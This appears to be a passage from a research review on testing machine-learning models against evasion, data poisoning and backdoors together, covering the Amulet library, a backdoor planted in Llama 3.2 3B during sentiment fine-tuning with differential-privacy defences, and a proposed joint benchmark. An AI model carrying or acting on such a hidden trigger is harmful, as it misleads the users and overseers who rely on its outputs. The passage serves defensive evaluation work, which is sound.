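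Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, offer software for more tests of this kind. They surveyed 11 earlier libraries and found none that could measure how a defence affects unrelated risks. Amulet covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and includes PGD attacks, adversarial training, and backdoors in images and text. A developer could use it to measure evasion and poisoning on the same model, but the published experiments cover other subjects, such as the effect of adversarial training on model theft.

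One experiment shows why a test needs several levels of poison. The researchers planted a backdoor in Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, while fine-tuning it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then repeated the fine-tuning with differential privacy, once at a strict setting and once at a looser one.

| Poisoned reviews, out of 67,349 | Success without defence | Success with strict privacy | Success with looser privacy |
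| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100.0% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

The same defence can look excellent, mediocre or useless depending on the amount of poison. Waheed and colleagues explain that the protection weakens as more examples push in the same direction. With very small amounts of poison, results vary widely between runs. With six poisoned reviews and no defence, the attack's success rate ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%, so a single run could be misleading.

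### What single-threat benchmarks miss

Most public benchmarks score one threat at a time. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under evasion and does not poison their training data. BackdoorBench compares defences on poisoned data, but its main scores are clean accuracy and the backdoor's success rate, not accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues created a standard benchmark for poisoning and backdoor attacks because earlier studies had tested them under inconsistent conditions. They found that the attacks' success depends heavily on details of the test, and that some attacks may not work in realistic settings. Adding evasion creates more details that can differ between studies, which can make their results harder to compare.

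Good scores on two separate benchmarks do not show that a model is robust to both threats together. An evasion benchmark would have revealed no problem with Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, although the network's backdoor almost always worked.

Testing against only some of the threats can rank methods in the wrong order. In the comparison by Bennouna and colleagues, PGD plus DPA did worse than ordinary training when a small sample was combined with poisoning alone (37.0% against 28.8%) or evasion alone (47.1% against 43.9%). When all three were present, PGD plus DPA did better by 7.0 points.

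### What a joint test would need

The weaknesses of these experiments suggest what a better one should contain:

- Several levels of each source, including zero, in every combination. The results for differential privacy and for energy management both changed completely with the amount or strength of poison.
- Poison that the attacker designs against the training method under test, as well as random errors. It should include correctly labelled images with a patch, which AT can make more effective, and small changes to many images.
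- At least one coordinated attack, such as a backdoor that works only when the attacker also perturbs the image.
- Evasion at the usual sizes, measured with AutoAttack and with an attack adapted to the defence. If the defence might hide its gradients, the test also needs attacks that do not use them.
- Clean accuracy, accuracy under evasion and backdoor success for the same trained model, with and without perturbations on the triggered images.
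- A validation set that the attacker can poison too, unless the developers would really have trusted data.
- Equal effort in tuning every method, and baselines that include early-stopped AT and AT with synthetic images. A test of the HR loss should also report which parameters validation chose, so that readers can see when it has turned into a simpler method.
- Repeated runs, with the worst result as well as the average.

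Such a test would be slow mainly because of the parameter search. At the speed Bennouna and colleagues measured, 300 epochs of HR training on CIFAR-10 take almost 14 hours. With three levels of poison, three sample sizes (all, half and a quarter of the data), ten trials and 64 parameter settings, training would take about five years on one such machine. Setting the parameters in advance from the stated threat would reduce this to about a month. Stronger evasion attacks would add only testing time. The code for HR training is public in *Holistic Robust Neural Networks*, so a researcher could begin by repeating the 2023 comparison with stronger attacks and an early-stopped baseline.
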